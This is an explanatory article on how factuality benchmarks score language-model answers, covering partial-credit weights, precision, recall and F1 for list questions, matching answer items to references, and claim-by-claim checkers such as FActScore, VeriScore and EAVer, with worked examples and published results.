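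Feng and colleagues set the credit values by hand before the first run. They later tried 729 alternative tables, and the average error against human labels stayed between 0.073 and 0.081. But only 0.4% of the answers fell in the 0.85 row and 0.6% in the 0.6 row, so the weights for partial answers couldn't matter much. Partly correct answers are far more common among long answers and lists.

Other graders make different choices:

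- Eletter and colleagues gave an answer 0.5 if the evidence partly supported it and 0.25 if the judge model was uncertain. In their separate check of individual claims, an uncertain claim got 0.
- *DeepWeb-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for research systems, gives half credit by default to a figure that is outside the tolerance but has the right sign and direction. If sales grew by 12% and the answer is 40%, it can earn 0.5. This is a false statement, whereas the 0.6 in FactForm is for answers that are merely incomplete.
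- Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024), in *From Single to Multi*, studied summaries of several documents and treated partly matching points as correct. They counted as hallucinated any point that matched no reference point, whether or not it was false. The treatment of partial matches changed results by less than 5% for news articles but by about 30% for conversations.
- Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, dropped partial answers from the calculation because any weight would be subjective. In their study "partially" meant correct at another level of detail, such as a year for a date. Together with unattempted and unverifiable answers, these made up less than 5% of responses, and other ways of handling them changed little.

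Credit doesn't have to be proportional to how much of an answer is correct. In one part of Vietnam's school-leaving exam, each question consists of four statements to mark true or false. The ministry awards 0, 0.10, 0.25, 0.50 and 1.00 points for zero, one, two, three and four correct responses. In *Measuring the Partial-Credit Gap*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested eight language models on 21 of these exams and compared the official scores with proportional credit, which gives 0.25 points for each statement judged correctly.

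The official scale favors models whose errors are concentrated in fewer questions. For example, if two candidates each get 12 of 16 statements right over four questions, one who gets three right in every question earns 2 points, while one who gets three questions completely right and one completely wrong earns 3. Proportional credit would give both candidates 3 points. The official scale also gives less credit for guessing. A candidate who flips a coin for every statement earns an average of 0.31 points per question, compared with 0.50 under proportional credit.

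Qwen3.5-27B judged 92.6% of the statements correctly but scored only 0.884 points per question on the ministry's scale. On the 2025 History exam, switching from proportional to official marks lowers it from the 90th to the 77th percentile of 481,293 human candidates. Both figures are valid. The ministry chose to give three right judgments out of four half the credit of four, and a different exam board could choose otherwise. F1, the usual score for lists, is also a partial-credit scale with its own built-in choices.

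### Facts on which sources disagree

Partial credit is less straightforward when there is no agreed answer. *Blind Men and the Elephant* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,094 questions for which reliable sources report different values. For example, one source gives Mother Teresa's date of birth as August 26, 1910, and another as August 27. The models had to answer from memory and were told to state every value they recalled and to note that sources disagree.

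A judge model then gave full credit if the answer covered all the recorded values, partial credit if it covered some but not all, and no credit if it covered none. An answer with a material contradiction also got no credit, even if it covered every recorded value. A material contradiction was a value outside the reference set that the answer clearly endorsed and that made the answer wrong or seriously ambiguous. Background details, explicitly rejected values and reasonable approximations did not count against an answer.

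This is stricter on false additions than FactForm, which lets an answer containing one keep a quarter of its credit. It also measures whether a model remembers a disagreement, rather than whether its answer is true. In the Mother Teresa case, the models with full credit typically explained that she was born on August 26 and baptised on the 27th. A model that says only "August 26" gives her birth date correctly but gets partial credit. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that a recorded value may reflect an error in its source. It is useful to know whether a model remembers the disagreement, but a partial answer here can be more accurate than the label "partial" or a weight of 0.5 suggests.

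Partial answers were very common. Kimi K3 had the highest share of complete answers among the 32 models, at 52.4%, and another 45.3% of its answers were partial. Pan and colleagues report the shares of complete, partial and failed answers for every model without combining them into a weighted total, so readers can test the effect of different weights.

### When the weight decides the ranking

Take two invented models that each answer 100 questions. Model X gives 50 correct, 10 partial and 40 wrong answers. Model Y gives 40 correct, 35 partial and 25 wrong ones. If a partial answer earns $w$, the totals are

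$$X = 50 + 10w \qquad Y = 40 + 35w$$

They are equal at $w = 0.4$. Below that X is the better model, and above it Y is.

| Credit for a partial answer | X | Y | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | 40 | all-or-nothing scores |
| 0.4 | 54 | 54 | |
| 0.5 | 55 | 57.5 | Eletter and colleagues |
| 0.6 | 56 | 61 | Feng and colleagues, for incomplete answers |
| 1 | 60 | 75 | Belem and colleagues |
| Left out | 55.6 | 61.5 | Calderon and colleagues |

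The last row leaves partial answers out. X then has 50 correct answers out of 90 and Y has 40 out of 65, so Y scores higher. Leaving partial answers out has the same effect as giving each of them the model's average score on its other answers, which is 0.56 for X and 0.62 for Y. Partial answers therefore still get a weight, but it differs from model to model. This hardly matters in the data of Calderon and colleagues because partial answers are rare there.

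The credit given to partial answers also changes how real models rank. On the disputed facts of Pan and colleagues, MiniMax-M3 gave 36.2% complete and 55.9% partial answers, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave 32.0% and 64.1%. The two models tie when a partial answer earns 0.52 of full credit. At 0.5, MiniMax-M3 leads by 64.2 to 64.0, and at 0.6 it trails by 69.8 to 70.4. Full credit for partial answers would move Gemini 3.5 Flash from fourth place to first, though the top four models would then be within a point of each other.

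For this reason, authors who publish a weighted total should also publish the number of answers in each class, which readers can't work out from the total alone. A score of 57.5 at half credit could come from model Y, or from a model with 45 correct, 25 partly correct and 30 wrong answers. Fixing the weight before the first run, as Feng and colleagues did, prevents anyone from choosing it to favour a particular model, but readers with other needs still can't apply their own weight without the counts.

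A reader can also use the counts to check whether the weights affect which model ranks higher. If one model has more correct answers than another, and also more correct and partly correct answers combined, it scores higher at every weight between 0 and 1. With more classes, the reader can apply the same test by adding the counts from the best class down and comparing the models' totals at each step.

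The human labels that Yotkova and colleagues collected can be used to check whether a ranking of real models depends on the credit given to each class. Out of 999 answers each, GPT-4o had 614 in the top three classes and Gemini 2.0 Flash had 418. Adding answers with true additions raised the counts to 827 and 532, adding partial answers raised them to 864 and 783, and adding answers with false additions raised them to 870 and 790. GPT-4o led at every step, so it ranks higher under any weights that respect the class order, provided that invalid and contradictory answers earn the same credit. It also led the much smaller Qwen3-8B by 614 to 586, and by 827 to 811 with true additions, but trailed by 864 to 884 once partial answers were included. If true additions earn full credit and false additions none, Qwen3-8B moves ahead when the weight for partial answers exceeds about 0.44. The counts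 also let readers see that GPT-4o's lead of 16 answers in a thousand, before partial answers are included, is too small to show which model is better.

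## How are answers with several correct items scored?

For a list question, a grader can count the true, false and missing items in an answer. The formula that combines these counts into one score determines how much each kind of error lowers it.

### Precision, recall and F1 for the six answers

For an answer with $t$ true, $f$ false and $m$ missing items, precision is $t/(t+f)$ and recall is $t/(t+m)$. F1 then simplifies to

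$$F_1 = \frac{2t}{2t + f + m}$$

B has three true items, no false ones and two missing ones, so its F1 is $6 / (6 + 0 + 2) = 0.75$. The formulas treat an answer as a set, so the order of the countries doesn't matter, and naming Germany twice doesn't raise the score.

| | Answer | Precision | Recall | F1 | F0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | All five neighbours | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| B | Three neighbours | 1 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.88 |
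| C | All five and Slovenia | 0.83 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.86 |
| D | Two neighbours, two false | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| E | "I don't know" | undefined | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F | Two neighbours, unsure of the rest | 1 | 0.40 | 0.57 | 0.77 |

E's precision is undefined, but the counting formula still gives it an F1 of 0. F's "I am not sure of the others" doesn't affect any of these numbers.

Precision is the part of the score that measures truthfulness, and A, B and F all have a precision of 1. But F1 puts C well above B, although C contains a false statement and B doesn't. A more general version of the score, $F_\beta$, lets the user choose how heavily missing items count:

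$$F_\beta = \frac{(1+\beta^2)\,t}{(1+\beta^2)\,t + f + \beta^2 m}$$

F1 is the case $\beta = 1$, where a false item counts as much as a missing one. C has one error for five correct items and B has two errors for three, so C scores higher. The last column of the table uses $\beta = 0.5$, a common choice when precision matters more. A false item then counts as much as four missing ones, and B scores 0.88 to C's 0.86. B and C tie when a false item counts as much as 3.3 missing ones, and answer F ties with C only at 7.5. By this formula, someone who thinks an invented country is three times as bad as a missing one should still prefer C to B.

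### How many items does the reader want?

Most question-answering benchmarks of the early 2020s had a single short answer per question. *QAMPARI* (Amouyal, Wolfson and colleagues, 2022) instead collected questions with long lists of answers, such as which players the Brooklyn Nets drafted. The lists came from Wikipedia tables and from Wikidata, a database of facts linked to Wikipedia. Every question has at least five correct items, and the average is 13. The best system reached an average F1 of 32.8 out of 100. F1 combines precision, the share of a system's items that are correct, with recall, the share of the correct items that it finds. One system had a recall of 47.9% but a precision of only 28.2%, while another had a precision of 41.3% but a recall of 7.8%.

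Long reference lists are often incomplete. To find out how much this matters, Amouyal and colleagues had one of their team spend up to 12 minutes on each of 200 questions looking for missing correct items, which turned up for 70% of the questions. When they rescored four systems with the expanded lists, precision rose by about 5 to 6 points. The ranking by F1 stayed the same, which they take as evidence that the original lists are good enough for comparing systems. But the gap between the best systems of the two main types shrank from 3.9 points to 2.6, so incomplete lists can penalise some systems more than others.

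*RoMQA* (Zhong, Shi and colleagues, 2022) used even longer lists, with a median of 11 correct items and a mean of 108.6. In one version of the test, a system had to pick the correct items from 100 candidates. The best system that had to find its own evidence got an F1 of 63.8, but it picked exactly the right set on only 7.0% of questions. Accepting all 100 candidates every time scored 33.5, so an F1 in the thirties on this test doesn't necessarily show any knowledge. *RoMQA* also grouped related questions, such as those about pianists born in Paris and classical pianists born elsewhere, and took the lowest F1 in each group. The average of these lowest scores was 37.9 for the same system.

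In the other version, without candidates, Zhong and colleagues dropped recall and measured precision over ten items. They did this because the full set can be too hard to list, and because a person who asks for British footballers may only want some examples.

Gao, Yen and colleagues (2023), in *Enabling Large Language Models to Generate Text with Citations*, made a similar argument but kept recall. On questions from QAMPARI, they gave full recall to any answer with at least five correct items and scored precision as usual. If a question has 13 correct items, an answer with five of them gets a recall of 1 under this rule instead of 0.38. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models to Generate Text with Citations via Fine-grained Rewards*, used the same rule to evaluate a model they had trained to cite its sources.

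Whether the rule makes sense depends on the question. One example question in Gao and colleagues is about films with the actress Gong Li, and five are plenty for someone who wants to watch one. But Amouyal and colleagues mention a question about which drugs are effective against skin cancer, where the sixth drug might be the one a patient needs. The rule would not change any score on a question about Switzerland's neighbours, because there are exactly five.

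### Averaging over questions

As with hallucination rates, a benchmark can average the scores of its questions or pool the items from all of them. The choice matters most when the lists of correct items differ greatly in length. Suppose a model names all five neighbours of Switzerland, but only 19 of the 95 people who have played for a football club. Its average recall per question is 60%, but its pooled recall is 24%, because the football question supplies 95 of the 100 items. With lists as uneven as those of Zhong and colleagues, a few questions with very long lists would largely determine a pooled score. The average per question is closer to what someone asking a single question can expect.

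*Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* averages scores in a third way, by type of fact. Its dataset, YAGO-QA, has 19,137 questions from YAGO, a cleaned-up subset of Wikidata, and about a third of them have more than one correct item. The paper scores each item separately to get precision and recall, then averages these over 50 types of fact, such as awards won or country of citizenship, because some types are easier to predict and could inflate a pooled score.

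Two benchmarks that both average over questions can still compute F1 at different stages. Amouyal and colleagues compute an F1 for every question and average those. In the results for YAGO-QA, each F1 equals the harmonic mean of the average precision and the average recall. The second method never gives a lower number, and it gives a higher one whenever the balance between precision and recall varies from question to question. For example, the system with 47.9% recall and 28.2% precision has an F1 of 30.5 by the first method. It would have 35.5 by the second, which is above 32.8, the best score by the first method. F1 scores from different papers are therefore only comparable if the papers average in the same way.

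### Deciding whether two items match

All of these scores depend on deciding whether an item in the answer is the same as one on the reference list. Comparing the text letter by letter fails when something has several names. *Retrieval-Constrained Decoding Reveals Underestimated Parametric Knowledge in Language Models* gives the example of a question about who owns a Paris metro station. The reference answer is "RATP (Régie Autonome des Transports Parisiens)", but the model may answer "RATP Group". Accepting approximate matches doesn't solve the problem, because the wrong answer "Paris" is closer to the reference text than "RATP Group" is.

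The paper's solution is to allow the model, at each step, to add only text that leads to a name on a list of candidates. The list has exactly one name for each person or thing. This raised the F1 of Llama-3.1-70B from 32.3 to 46.0, and the paper concludes that ordinary scoring underestimates what models know.

The list also gave a strong hint, because for each question it contained only candidates of the right type (for example, only awards for a question about awards). When the researchers used one list of 3.6 million candidates for all questions, the F1 was 35.8, so most of the gain for this model seems to come from the hint. For the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, about two thirds of the gain remained.

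Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran let the model write freely, then match the items in its answer to the correct ones. Their benchmark, ListQA, has 9,045 questions that people wrote from 3,765 Wikipedia tables. The rules allow 3 to 10 items per list, but the actual lists have 3 to 8, with an average of 4.67. Some questions only ask for names, such as which films won a particular award. Multi-part questions also ask for details of each item, such as the opening year, city and capacity of each stadium. About 70% of the questions specify a period so that the correct answer doesn't change over time. A second annotator checked every question, and a later audit of 481 questions found errors in 8, mostly unclear wording.

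The scoring has four steps:

1. A program finds the numbered items in the answer and in the reference.
2. It compares the words of every item in the answer with those of every item in the reference, and chooses the set of pairs with the greatest total overlap. Each item can belong to only one pair.
3. A judge model, GPT-OSS-120B, marks each pair correct or incorrect. Items in the answer without a partner count as false.
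4. The program computes precision, recall and F1 for the question. The final score is the average F1 over all questions.

The second step is an assignment problem, in which the program pairs items in the answer with items in the reference so that the total word overlap is as high as possible. Suppose the question is which countries border Angola, and the answer includes "Democratic Republic of Congo" and "Republic of Congo", while the reference has "Republic of the Congo" and "Democratic Republic of the Congo". If the program pairs each country with itself, the word overlaps are 0.89 and 0.86, for a total of 1.75. If it swaps them, both overlaps are 0.75 and the total is 1.5, so it chooses the correct pairs.

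Pairing also reduces the number of judgments the judge model has to make. For two lists of five items, it makes five judgments instead of the 25 needed to compare every item in one list with every item in the other. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran checked 3,313 pairings by hand and found 99.7% of them correct. The final scores agree closely with those of human graders.

A correct item may go unmatched if it shares no words with its counterpart in the reference. For example, "Holland" would presumably not be matched with "Netherlands" and would count as false. Such cases seem to be rare, because matching by meaning instead of shared words changed the overall score by less than 0.2 points out of 100 for each of the two models on which the researchers tried it.

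Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran illustrate the scoring with a question about which films won the Silwerskerm Award, a South African film prize, for best feature between 2017 and 2022.

| Reference | Answer | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| *Vaselinetjie* | *Vaselinetjie* | correct |
| *Poppie Nongena* | *Poppie Nongena* | correct |
| *Gaia* | *Gaia* | correct |
| *Kanarie* | – | missing |
| – | *Wonderlus* | false |

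*Wonderlus* was a nominee in 2017 but did not win. Three of the answer's four items are correct, and they cover three of the four items on the reference list, so precision, recall and F1 are all 0.75. Answer B has the same F1 but contains nothing false, so a reader who sees only the F1 can't tell whether an answer invented anything.

### How models score on lists

Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran tested 34 models from eight families: GPT, Claude, Gemini, Nova, DeepSeek, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. The models had to answer from memory. Some ran in a "thinking" mode, in which the model writes out its reasoning before it answers. These are some of the F1 scores, out of 100:

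| Model | Thinking | All questions | Names only | Multi-part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | yes | 60.7 | 67.7 | 50.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | yes | 56.4 | 63.7 | 45.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | yes | 37.9 | 46.2 | 25.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | no | 36.5 | 44.5 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | yes | 36.2 | 45.0 | 23.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | no | 35.0 | 42.1 | 24.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | no | 34.6 | 43.0 | 22.4 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | no | 29.3 | 36.7 | 18.3 |
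| Ministral 3 3B | no | 3.3 | 5.1 | 0.5 |

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have since released newer models, so these figures don't show what the best current models can do. The two highest scores come from preview versions that Google offered in April 2026.

The study's main result is that no model reached 37 without thinking. That result leaves out the Gemini 3 models, which can't run without thinking, while GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 ran only without it, so the top scores aren't directly comparable. Thinking probably explains only part of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 24-point lead over GPT-5.4. Gemini 3.1 Pro used a low thinking setting, and thinking added between 2.7 and 9.2 points in the eight models that the researchers tested both ways.

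Every model did worse on multi-part questions. GPT-5.4 fell from 44.5 to 24.9. Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran attribute the drop mainly to the questions requiring more knowledge, but the scoring rule also contributes. The judge model marks an item correct only if all the requested details are right. If an item consists of a stadium's name and five details, and a model has an independent 90% chance of getting each of these six facts right, only about 53% of its items will count as correct.

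A more lenient measure in the same study supports this explanation. It is the share of names and details, each checked separately, that appear anywhere in the answer. By this measure, Claude Opus 4.6 without thinking did slightly better on multi-part questions (42.1%) than on questions that ask only for names (38.9%), and Gemini 3.1 Pro did about equally well on both (59.4% and 59.9%). The measure probably overstates performance on multi-part questions, since details like "won" or "2018" can appear by chance. Still, a good part of the drop seems to come from requiring every detail to be right.

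When the researchers also gave nine models the Wikipedia page on which each question was based, F1 rose by 34 to 65 points. Claude Opus 4.6 went from 34.6 to 84.7, Gemma 4 31B from 16.0 to 80.5 and Ministral 3 3B from 3.3 to 37.6. The better models could build the list once they had the page, so most of the low scores reflect facts that the models couldn't recall. Some of the gain may instead come from copying, because the page contains the table from which the annotators took the reference list, and a model that copies the table also reproduces the reference's wording and any omissions. With the page, Claude Opus 4.6 did nearly as well on multi-part questions (82.8) as on the others (86.0). One would expect this if errors in the details had caused much of the drop, because a model that rarely gets a detail wrong loses few items to the all-or-nothing rule.

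### Weak points of the list score

A true item that is missing from the reference list counts as false. Each list in ListQA comes from a single Wikipedia table, and the researchers did not check whether other sources had more items. Experience with QAMPARI suggests that this could lower precision by several points. The effect is probably smaller in ListQA, because a question about one award in a few named years is less likely to have correct items that the table omits.

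The judge model's instructions are also inconsistent about additional facts. The judge should accept an answer that adds the birth date of one of Barack Obama's daughters to her name, although the question asks only for names and the birth date isn't in the reference. But it should reject an answer that adds career statistics to the years Tom Brady played for the New England Patriots, because the statistics can't be checked against the reference.

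Facts outside the numbered list get no credit. One question asked for undefeated college basketball teams, with the year, record and result for each. A model listed the teams, years and records but put the results in a sentence below the list, so the results didn't count. Answer A, written as a single line, would score 0 because the program scores only numbered lines. But the instructions ask for numbered lines, and most models comply. With thinking turned off, Claude Opus 4.6 failed to write a list on 1.5% of the questions but had an F1 of zero on 39%, so missing lists account for few of its zeros.

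Abstaining also scores 0, so E gets the same score as an answer with five invented countries. The instructions also state that every answer has at least three items, which may lead a model that can recall only two to guess a third.

About 15% of the questions ask for items in a particular order, such as the first four winners of a prize. The main score ignores order, so Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran compute a second score for these questions that compares items position by position. An answer that names the right four winners but swaps the first two gets 1 on the main score and 0.5 on the second. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 55.5 on these questions when order was ignored and 43.1 when it counted. The second score is harsh, because an answer that left out the first winner and listed the other three in the right order would get 0, as every item would be one place off.

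### The same facts asked separately and together

A model can also fail on a list because it has to produce several facts at once, even if it could give each one when asked separately. To test this, Obaid ul Islam, Lauscher and Glavaš (2025), in *The Curious Case of Factual (Mis)Alignment between LLMs' Short- and Long-Form Answers*, chose 600 Wikipedia topics, half with many readers and half with few, and had a language model write five factual questions about each. They asked the five questions both separately and combined into one long question. Every fact has a reference answer, so the score for the long answer is the share of the five requested facts that it gets right. This is a kind of recall, and false statements about anything else don't affect it.

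The test covered 16 models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with between 1 and 12 billion parameters. Most of the models got between 30% and 50% of the facts right in either form. All but the two smallest did better when they answered the questions separately.

For 73–78% of the facts, the two forms agreed, meaning that both answers were right or both were wrong. A model that gets 40% right in each form would show 52% agreement by chance alone. Most of the agreement came from failures, since every model got more facts wrong in both forms than right in both. Two wrong answers counted as agreement even if they were different, such as "264 to 243 BCE" and "264 to 241 AD" when the correct dates are 264 to 241 BCE.

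In the long answers, accuracy fell steadily from 51.3% for the first fact requested to 30.1% for the fifth. Obaid ul Islam and colleagues suggest that handling several requests at once makes recall progressively worse, but the later questions may also have been harder. If order were the only cause, the models should have got about 51% of the facts right when answering each question separately, because every fact then comes first. Most models scored below that. Asking the five questions in random order would show how much of the decline is due to position.

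Correct and incorrect answers also came in streaks. After four correct facts in a row, the chance that the next one was correct was 57%, compared with a baseline of 30%. After three errors in a row, it was 24%, down from 45%. The researchers describe this as momentum, in which errors lead to more errors. However, a model that has just got four facts right is probably writing about a well-known topic, and one that has got three wrong about an obscure one, so the same streaks would appear even if no answer influenced the next. One could check this by looking for streaks in the separate answers, where the model can't see what it wrote before.

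## How is running prose checked claim by claim?

A biography has no numbered items for a program to count and no reference list to compare them with. Someone has to turn the prose into separate claims and find evidence for each one. Most methods do this in six steps:

1. Split the text into claims.
2. Rewrite each claim so that it makes sense on its own, for example by replacing "she" with a name.
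3. Drop anything that nobody could check, such as opinions and advice.
4. Look for evidence in an encyclopedia or on the web.
5. Label each claim as supported or unsupported by that evidence.
6. Divide the number of supported claims by the number of all claims.

The result is the text's precision, the share of its claims that count as true, and a claim counts as true if a source supports it. Language models usually do every step except the search.

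### One biography, six scores

Here is a short biography: "Marie Curie was a physicist and chemist, born in Warsaw in 1867. She won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905 and the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 1911. She was the most inspiring scientist of her generation." She won the physics prize in 1903, not 1905. The last sentence is an opinion, and everything else is true.

A checker could treat each sentence as one claim, or make one claim per event or state, such as "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867". It could also split the text as finely as possible. The sentence "Marie Curie won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 1905" would then yield two true claims, that she was a scientist and that she won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and one false claim, that she won it in 1905.

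| Unit | Score if the opinion counts | Score if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence | 1 of 3 (33%) | 1 of 2 (50%) |
| Event or state | 3 of 5 (60%) | 3 of 4 (75%) |
| Smallest piece | 8 of 10 (80%) | 8 of 9 (89%) |

The text has the same single error however it is split. Finer splits score higher because they separate the wrong date from the true details around it, and each of those details then counts as correct. None of the splits is wrong, but scores are comparable only if the same splitter produced them. Even then they may not be, because Amatya and colleagues found that two runs of the same scoring method returned identical claim lists for fewer than half of the responses.

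Rewriting the claims can also change the score. Suppose the biography had said that Curie won the physics prize in 1911. If the checker shortens this to "Marie Curie won a Nobel Prize in 1911", a web search will confirm the claim and the checker will miss the error. *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) therefore compares an extracted claim with a second version that includes as much context as possible. If the evidence supports the short version but not the full one, the extraction left out important context.

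### FActScore, SAFE and VeriScore

Min and colleagues introduced FActScore in 2023 to score biographies of people with a Wikipedia page. The score is the share of supported facts in each biography, averaged over the biographies that the model didn't decline to write. In the original study, a language model split the text into facts, human annotators corrected the split, and other annotators checked each fact against Wikipedia. This cost about $4 per biography, so the researchers also built an automatic version. It retrieves passages from the person's Wikipedia page and asks a language model whether the fact is true or false.

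The human annotators gave InstructGPT a score of 42.5%, ChatGPT 58.3% and PerplexityAI, which could search the web, 71.5%. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure. These figures are too old to describe current models.

Min and colleagues define FActScore without a penalty for short answers, so a biography with only one supported fact scores 100%. They recommend reporting the average number of facts and the share of refusals alongside the score. Many later methods use F1@K, which also gives credit for the number of supported claims in an answer.

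SAFE, from 2024, replaced Wikipedia with Google Search so that it could check text on other topics. This made the second step necessary. FActScore could leave "his notable film credits include *The Game*" as it was because it already had the actor's Wikipedia page, but a search engine needs his name. SAFE therefore rewrites each claim to add such details, then checks whether the claim is relevant to the question. It can run several searches per claim before reaching a verdict. In *EAVer*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) count up to 13 model and search calls for a single relevant claim.

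SAFE's relevance check was meant to remove claims that don't help to answer the question, but it also removed some that do. Song, Kim and Iyyer (2024), in *VERISCORE*, ran SAFE's extraction on five texts and found that it discarded 11% of 211 claims. More than half of the discarded claims were relevant, including the construction dates of a castle in an answer about beautiful castles. The sample was small, and Song and colleagues were proposing a competing method, but discarding the castle's dates was clearly a mistake.

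The VeriScore paper's main objection to FActScore and SAFE is that they try to check everything. SAFE extracted "I am 1000% better" from one text and "3.2 is a number" from another. VeriScore instead extracts only *verifiable claims*. Each describes a single event or state, with whatever details of time and place a reader needs to identify it. The extractor sees up to three sentences before the current one and one after it, so it can replace pronouns during extraction. For the Curie biography, this method should give the 75% in the table.

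Three annotators compared claim lists from both methods and preferred VeriScore's in 334 of 360 judgments. They were asked which list had more verifiable and less unverifiable content, which is what VeriScore was designed to produce. Its extractor also gives sensible results on different kinds of text. It found 2.31 claims per sentence in continuations of non-fiction books and 0.03 in short stories.

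Song and colleagues then scored 16 models on six kinds of question. GPT-4o had the highest average, 66.5. The best open model, Mixtral 8x22B, averaged 58.5, and the tiny Gemma 2B averaged 27.4. These are F1@K scores, so they aren't comparable with the FActScore percentages. The models are all long out of date.

### Newer checkers and what they cost

VeriScore takes about 100 seconds to check an average answer of 14 sentences and 23 claims, because it makes 14 calls to extract the claims, 23 searches and 23 calls to verify them. In *VeriFastScore*, Rajendhran, Zadeh and colleagues (2025) trained a small model to extract and verify the claims in one pass. Their method searches for evidence for each sentence instead of each claim, and takes about 23 seconds per answer.

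VeriFastScore's scores correlated with VeriScore's at 0.80 for individual answers and 0.94 for the averages of 12 models. It is therefore a good substitute for VeriScore when ranking models, but less so when judging a single answer. Of the claims that VeriScore extracted, VeriFastScore gave 66% the same label and 18% a different one, and missed 15%. Since it was trained on VeriScore's output, it probably learned some of VeriScore's mistakes.

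EAVer reduces the number of searches further. It groups claims about the same person or thing, searches only if it is unsure about a group, and reuses what it has found. Zheng and colleagues compared it with older methods on a benchmark with human labels:

| Checker | Searches per answer | Macro-F1 (%) | Unsupported claims passed (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FActScore | 35.9 | 64.6 | 47.4 |
| SAFE | 106.9 | 62.1 | 65.6 |
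| VeriScore | 19.2 | 60.9 | 50.3 |
| VeriFastScore | 15.6 | 65.0 | 36.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 alone | 0 | 72.2 | 42.1 |
| EAVer | 3.1 | 74.1 | 35.9 |

Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores for supported and unsupported claims, so a checker can't score well by labelling every claim as supported. The last column shows the share of unsupported claims that the checker labelled as supported. Even for the best checker, this share was more than a third, which makes the scored model look more truthful than it is.

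Without searching, Claude Opus 4.8 scored higher on macro-F1 than all four older methods, partly because those methods mostly used GPT-4.1, an older model. On a second benchmark, whose labels came from VeriScore, Claude scored 65.1 and VeriFastScore 70.6. I would trust the human labels more, but the difference shows how much a checker's measured accuracy depends on where the labels come from.

*ElementCheck* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2026) avoids splitting sentences where it can. It maps which people, places and dates a sentence connects, then checks the sentence as a whole if the map is simple and checks each connection if it is not. It needed 26 model calls per answer, compared with 125 for SAFE. *FaStFact* (Wan, Tan and colleagues, 2025) reads whole web pages instead of the short snippets that a search engine displays. In Wang and colleagues' tests, FaStFact was slightly cheaper than ElementCheck,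 but it reached a verdict on only 44% of the sentences with GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, compared with 86% with Gemini 2.5 Flash. The choice of model can therefore matter as much as the choice of method.

None of these has replaced VeriScore so far. *Only Say What You Know* uses VeriScore as its main measure, with GPT-5 as the underlying model, and *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) runs it and three other methods on GPT-5.4. Because the underlying models have changed, a VeriScore from 2026 is not comparable with one from 2024.

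### "Unsupported" does not mean false

All three of the original methods put false claims and claims without evidence under one label. To see how much this matters, one can look at what human checkers found before merging the labels. Song and colleagues had annotators compare 320 claims with search results:

| Verdict | Claims |
|---|---|
| Supported | 176 |
| Contradicted | 9 |
| Not enough evidence | 128 |
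| Conflicting evidence | 7 |

VeriScore would count the last three rows as unsupported, which is 45% of the claims. But the search results contradicted only 3%. The true share of false claims could be anywhere in between, so it would be a mistake to report that 45% were false.

More searching doesn't always settle whether a claim is true. Song and colleagues took 15 of the inconclusive claims, read the full web pages and searched further. They confirmed one claim, found weak evidence against another and couldn't settle the other 13, two of which were too vague to check. In the FActScore study, Min and colleagues searched the whole web for 30 facts about little-known people that Wikipedia didn't support, and three turned out to be true. One was that a person had published a memoir, which their Wikipedia page didn't mention.

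The obvious fix is to add a third label, as ElementCheck does by labelling sentences as supported, refuted or lacking enough evidence. This makes the task harder. With GPT-4o-mini, ElementCheck's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on each label) was 74% with two labels and 57% with three, where guessing would give 50% and 33%. VeriScore also scored about 74% with two labels, but only 52% with three.

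A second search can help when the first finds too little. When a version of ElementCheck without the map-based shortcut searched again for the unresolved parts, it caught 52% of unsupported sentences, up from 16%, but recognised 89% of supported sentences, down from 95%.

Another repair is to calculate a probability for each claim. *FactReasoner* (2025) does this by linking claims to pieces of evidence that support or contradict them. *FACTCORRECTOR* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) uses the same approach and starts every claim at a probability of 0.5, which supporting evidence raises and contradicting evidence lowers. The system then labels claims above 0.5 true, those below 0.5 false and those at exactly 0.5 unverified. A claim with no relevant evidence stays at 0.5, so it no longer counts as false. But a claim at 0.51 counts as true, which seems too generous. A wider band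 for "unverified" would be easy to add.

### Repeated and trivial claims

SAFE split one sentence about Napoleon's house on Saint Helena into four claims: that Longwood House is a place, that it is a Napoleonic museum, that it is one of the best such museums, and that it is one of the best in the world. The last claim implies the other three, so if it is true, the sentence earns four credits instead of one. If the house were not a museum, the sentence would lose three credits.

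Repetition therefore gives more weight to whatever the text repeats, and a model can use this to raise its score. The Curie biography scores 3 out of 4, or 75%. If it also stated that Warsaw is a city, that physics is a science and that the Nobel Prize is an award, it would score 6 out of 7, or 86%, although the added claims tell the reader nothing useful.

VeriScore's rule of one event or state per claim prevents some of this, because "Longwood House is a place" would not normally be a separate claim. But Amatya and colleagues found that VeriScore still gives credit for supported claims that are irrelevant or repeat earlier ones. Over-splitting also remains common. When Zheng and colleagues compared each method's claims with a list made by people, the F1 scores were 31% for FActScore, 47% for VeriScore and 74% for EAVer. They attributed the low scores mainly to claims that were too fine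 or redundant.

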